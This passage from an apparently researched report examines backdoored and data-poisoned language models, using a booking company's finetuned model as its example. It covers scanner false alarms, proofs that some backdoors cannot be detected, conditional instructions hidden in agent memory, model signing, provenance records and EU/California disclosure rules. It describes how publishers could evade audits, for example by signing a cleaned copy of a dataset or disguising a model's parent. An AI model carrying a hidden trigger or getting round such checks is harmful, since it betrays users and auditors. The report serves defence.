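False alarms are less of a problem if they are easy to check. Microsoft's scanner gives a string with each alarm, which a person can test by typing it into the model. In one clean Llama model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that it almost set off an alarm. A reviewer would probably have recognised this as the model sticking to the subject. Ten thousand such alarms would be tedious to check but manageable for a large hub. A ranking of prompts or a list of words would take much more work to investigate.

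A second detector would also help, provided that it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and the errors were independent, 77 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain after both scans, so 44% of those alarms would be real. In practice, both detectors may raise false alarms on the same unusual models and miss some of the same backdoors.

The engineer is in a better position than the hub if she already has reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose a security researcher has found poisoned examples in one of the datasets on her model's card, and she puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm would raise that to 91%, and no alarm would lower it to about 1.4%. This calculation uses the detection rate for fixed replies, so a scan without an alarm should reassure her less about her model's payload.

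### What theory says about detection

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give certain neural networks a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the networks have two layers and use random features, and the proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems that amount to finding a hidden pattern in random-looking data. Choudhary and colleagues later extended this kind of result to pretrained image networks. For one class of deeper networks, Bogdanov and colleagues obtained backdoors that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect.

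An auditor who can't detect a backdoor can't recover its trigger either, because trying out the trigger would reveal the backdoor. The results therefore limit every method in the table above, at least for these kinds of networks. None of the results concerns language models, and they all assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, while the booking company's attacker could only supply training examples.

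That restriction may make detection possible. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a backdoor can be planted through poisoned examples only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from them during finetuning. According to Kaneko, any trigger that can be planted this way can also be reconstructed from the weights. The argument does not provide a detector that is practical to run on a large model. It is also little help to somebody who downloads weights from a malicious publisher, who can edit them directly.

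Another result describes how confident a defender can be in the best case:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

Here ε is how often the backdoored model deviates from normal behaviour, VC measures how complicated the functions in the model's family can be, and Θ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. A confidence of ½ is no better than tossing a coin. When the functions are simple and the deviations rare, the defender can be almost certain, because there are few ways for two simple functions to agree on nearly every input but differ on a chosen one. Large language models can represent extremely complicated functions, so the formula gives an auditor of these models very little assurance.

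Khilar cites a result that a backdoor reduces accuracy on clean data more when inputs like the trigger are more common in those data. This is a disadvantage for an attacker who uses the payment library as a trigger instead of a random string. But common words are the hardest triggers to identify with Khilar's weight comparison, so we can't tell from theory which kind of trigger an auditor is more likely to miss.

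All these detectors examine the weights, but an agent can also acquire a hidden instruction elsewhere. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists an agent's saved memory, document store, plugins and configuration files as places that can hold a conditional instruction without any change to the model. An attacker can add one months after the scan, and a second scan would give the same result because the weights would still be clean.

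## Signatures, provenance records and disclosure rules

A user who cannot tell from the weights whether a model has a backdoor can still check where the weights came from. The simplest check uses a checksum, a hash that the publisher posts for each file. If the booking company's engineer hashes her download and gets the same result, she has the file that the publisher hashed. But an intruder who can replace a file on a hub can usually replace a checksum on the same page. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, adds that a matching hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded the hash, not that they were ever the right bytes.

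A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The publisher has a private key s, which she keeps secret, and a public key v, which she gives to everyone. For a file M with hash H(M):

- σ = Sign(s, H(M)) produces the signature.
- Verify(v, H(M), σ) reports whether the signature is valid.

In practice nobody can produce a valid signature σ without the private key s, and changing one byte of the weights M makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the private key signed these exact weights. It does not prove that the signer was honest, that the key had not been stolen or that the training data were clean.

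A model usually comes as several files, and if the publisher signed each one separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that avoids this by using one signature to cover a list of every file's hash, including those of configuration files. If somebody altered a chat template after signing, verification would fail.

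Publishers also have to protect their private keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping one for years. The developer or the training software logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the certificate then go into a public log, so a company that watches the log can spot a rogue employee signing models in its name.

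The user still has to know whose signature to expect. The account that uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it validly as Open-OSS, and only a user who required OpenAI's signature would have noticed a problem.

| Attack | Does a checksum stop it? | Does a signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor poisons an honest finetuner's data | No | No |
| A malicious publisher finetunes a backdoored model | No | Only if she poses as somebody else |
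| An honest finetuner starts from a backdoored base model | Only if somebody tampered with a genuine base model and the finetuner has its original checksum | Only if the attacker tampered with somebody else's base model or posed as its publisher |
| An intruder replaces a file on the hub | Yes, if the user got the checksum elsewhere | Yes, unless the intruder has the key |

Signing works best against the attack in the last row. It would not have helped the booking company, because the honest group would have signed the poisoned model. The attacker who contributed the exercises never touched the group's computers. Google (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that signing at every step guarantees that users can trust a model, assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

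### Provenance records

A provenance record goes further than a signature on the files because it also describes how they were made. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes such a claim as identity A attesting that model X came from process P with inputs I. Other signed claims can cover a model's properties, such as a benchmark score. The user first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting A. Losing that trust hurts a large company much more than somebody who can easily open a new account.

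An attack on ordinary software shows both the use and the limits of these records. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a project that publishes image-recognition software. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and had valid attestations (signed statements of origin). A later batch, which the attackers uploaded with a leaked access token, had none. The attestations did not protect anyone who installed the first batch, but they helped investigators trace where each release came from.

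A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For a model, it can name the base model, datasets, software and licences. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not an adopted standard, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the list, but the signature only proves who made the claims. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean suggests using the OMS signature to protect the files, a second signed statement to describe how the publisher built the model, and a bill of materials to list what went into it. All three can use the same signed format.

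Software can act on a model's provenance record automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a computing cluster that blocked a correctly signed model because of the licence in its CycloneDX record. A company could use the same mechanism to block any model whose record lists a dataset known to be poisoned.

Suppose that the group behind the booking company's model had published a complete signed record. An outsider could check some of its claims much better than others:

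| Claim in the record | Can a third party verify it? |
|---|---|
| These are the hashes of the published files | Yes, by computing them again |
| This account signed the record | Yes, but not that its owner is honest |
| The model comes from this base model | Largely, by comparing the weights or the answers of the two models |
| The group merged this adapter into the base | Yes, if the adapter is public, by repeating the merge |
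| The training data were this file of 60,000 exercises | Only that the public file has the stated hash, not that the group trained on it and nothing else |
| Training used these settings and this code | Only by repeating the training, and even an honest repeat may give slightly different weights |
| The model got these benchmark scores | Yes, by running the benchmarks again |
| The group found no backdoor | No, although others can repeat a test that the group describes |

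The claim about training data is the most important one in a provenance record and among the hardest to check. A malicious publisher can release a cleaned copy of the data and sign a record containing that copy's hash. The signature will verify and the hash will match the public file, even though the model was trained on the poisoned version.

Trusted hardware could make this lie harder to tell. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a training pipeline that uses such hardware to help collect verifiable records of a model's origins. In such a system, a protected part of the computer can sign a statement of which program ran and which files it read. If the hash of the published dataset differed from the one in the statement, the publisher would have to explain why. For the honest group, the hardware would record that the group had trained on the poisoned file. The record would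 still be useful, because anyone could then search the right file for poison.

Provenance records also save time after someone finds a problem in a model. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) traced the descendants of PLIP, a model for analysing medical images whose training data may have included illegal images. They found at least four published medical models that relied on it. Reviewing each descendant took at least two hours, and the whole search took more than 60 hours, because they had to read papers and model cards in many different formats. They propose a shared repository of machine-readable records that could be used to warn the owners of affected models automatically. At the time, the repository had just over 50 records.

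### Adoption

Tools for signing models exist and work, but signing still depends mostly on volunteers and a few large companies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to HiddenLayer, which helped to develop the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting it. *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), a progress report from the OpenSSF working group, also lists IBM and Cohere as adopters.

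The same report lists integration with more model hubs as future work. It also describes a new group that plans to extend *Atlas* and connect it to OMS, and a proposal to change the signature format so that a model does not have more metadata files than model files. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that creates and checks these signatures, was still listed as an alpha (early) release.

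Signing on Hugging Face would help most users of finetuned models, but it is unclear how many models there have an OMS signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) included the hub in a comparison of signing practices, but it predates OMS. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), many model repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin, training data or later changes. For now, the engineer will probably find no signature on a small group's model, so she can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

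In a workflow that OpenSSF describes, the hub checks the signature itself and displays a "signed" label. Few users would check signatures by hand, so this is probably the only way to reach most of them. But some people will read "signed" as "safe". OpenSSF's own podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), encourages this by promising an "unshakeable chain of custody" for models and datasets, but even a perfect chain of custody would not detect poisoning that happened before a dataset was signed.

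### Inferring ancestry from a model's answers

If a company offers a model online without releasing its weights, an investigator cannot compare them with another model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers.

Let g be the model under investigation and f its suspected parent. The tester gives both models T short random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and compares only the first token of each answer. Their similarity is the share of prompts on which the tokens match:

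μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The expression in brackets equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Unrelated models also agree often, so the tester calculates the same figure, μᵢ, between g and each of m control models that are not ancestors of g. A z-test then gives a p-value for each control, which is the probability of a gap at least this large between μ and μᵢ if f were no closer to g than that control is.

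Suppose that the suspected parent matches g on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the most similar control matches on 440. The z-score is 0.08 / √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000), or about 3.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With several controls, the chance of a false result grows, so the test applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the k-th to be no greater than

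0.05 / (m − k + 1)

With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05. The test identifies f as the parent only if every comparison passes. If there are several possible parents, it compares the one most similar to g with all the others.

Nikolić and colleagues used two collections of popular models from Hugging Face to evaluate a test that looks for the parent of a derived model. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

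| Prompts per model | Precision, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion parameters | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test finds more parent models but also produces more false accusations, because it starts to detect small similarities that have other causes, such as overlapping training data. The 5% significance level therefore limits errors due to chance but not the rate of false accusations. When the tester had one particular parent in mind, precision was close to 100%.

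Precision also depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included medical and coding models. Two coding models may resemble each other simply because both write code, so the booking company would need other coding models as controls.

The test could expose a publisher who names the wrong base model. Suppose a model card claims descent from a clean Llama model, but the publisher started from a Qwen model with a known backdoor. An investigator could test both as possible parents, and a clear match with the Qwen model would contradict the card. If the test failed to match the Llama model, that would be much weaker evidence against the card, because the test misses at least a tenth of true parents.

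An attacker is more likely to start from a well-known clean model, add a backdoor and publish the result as a new base. If somebody finetunes that version and names only the clean original, both possible parents will closely resemble the finetuned model, so the test may not distinguish between them. The test also can't show which model is the parent and which is the child, because μ is the same in both directions. Nikolić and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or cases where publishers deliberately disguise a model's origin.

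Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which Help Net Security describes, compares the models' files instead. It first compares their architecture and, if that is inconclusive, features of the weights that tend to survive finetuning, such as the geometry of the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token). The first stage treats two models with identical architecture specifications as related. This saves time, but if somebody trained a new model from scratch with another model's specifications, the kit would report a relationship that did not exist.

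### What the law requires of a finetuner

Signatures and records are voluntary, and for most finetuned models so is disclosure. The EU's AI Act has the most relevant rules. Since August 2025, Article 53 has given the provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation of training and testing for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
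- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider who releases the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

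The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a finetuner becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the finetuner can't find out the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, the level above which they generally treat a text-generating model as general-purpose. Even then, the finetuner has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the AI Act differently.

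Suppose that the booking company's model has 8 billion parameters, that its base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and that the group went three times through 60,000 exercises of 500 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

- Base model: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Finetuning: 6 × 8 billion × 90 million = 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

| Threshold | Operations | How far below it the group's finetuning falls |
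|---|---|---|
| EU, modifier becomes a provider | 2.4 × 10²³ (a third of the base model's) | 56,000 times |
| EU, the same if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 7,700 times |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.3 million times |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 23 million times |

The group would have had to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider under the first test. Almost every hobbyist's adapter, merge or quantised copy is therefore outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and so are the backdoored models in most published experiments.

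California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Finetuning counts towards the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a frontier model, but developers qualify only if they have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. Somebody who finetunes another company's frontier model on a few thousand examples therefore does not qualify. Chae and colleagues cite the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as a reason why existing disclosure laws do little for people who use open-weight models.

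The computing power used to train a model is a very poor guide to whether it has a backdoor, though it may be a reasonable guide to how capable the model is. Training on fifty poisoned examples takes almost no computing power. Lawmakers who want to protect the users of finetuned models would do better to set a threshold based on how many people use a model.

Extending the full set of duties to every finetuner would be a mistake. If each of the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face required one hour of paperwork, the total would be about 1,500 years of full-time work, much of it on experiments that nobody else will run. Small groups might stop publishing, or publish without naming their sources. The benefit to users would also be modest, because the EU's public summary only has to name the main collections of training data. The group could have complied fully without revealing the poisoned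 exercises.

A shorter requirement would be much easier to meet. Finetuning software already knows the base model and the dataset files, so it could write their hashes into a signed record without any work by the publisher. A hub could require this record for models above a certain number of downloads. Attackers who inflated their download counts would only bring their models under the requirement sooner. A malicious publisher could still use altered software to write a false record. The requirement would mainly help people who download models from honest groups, because a security researcher who found poison in a dataset could look up every model trained on it.
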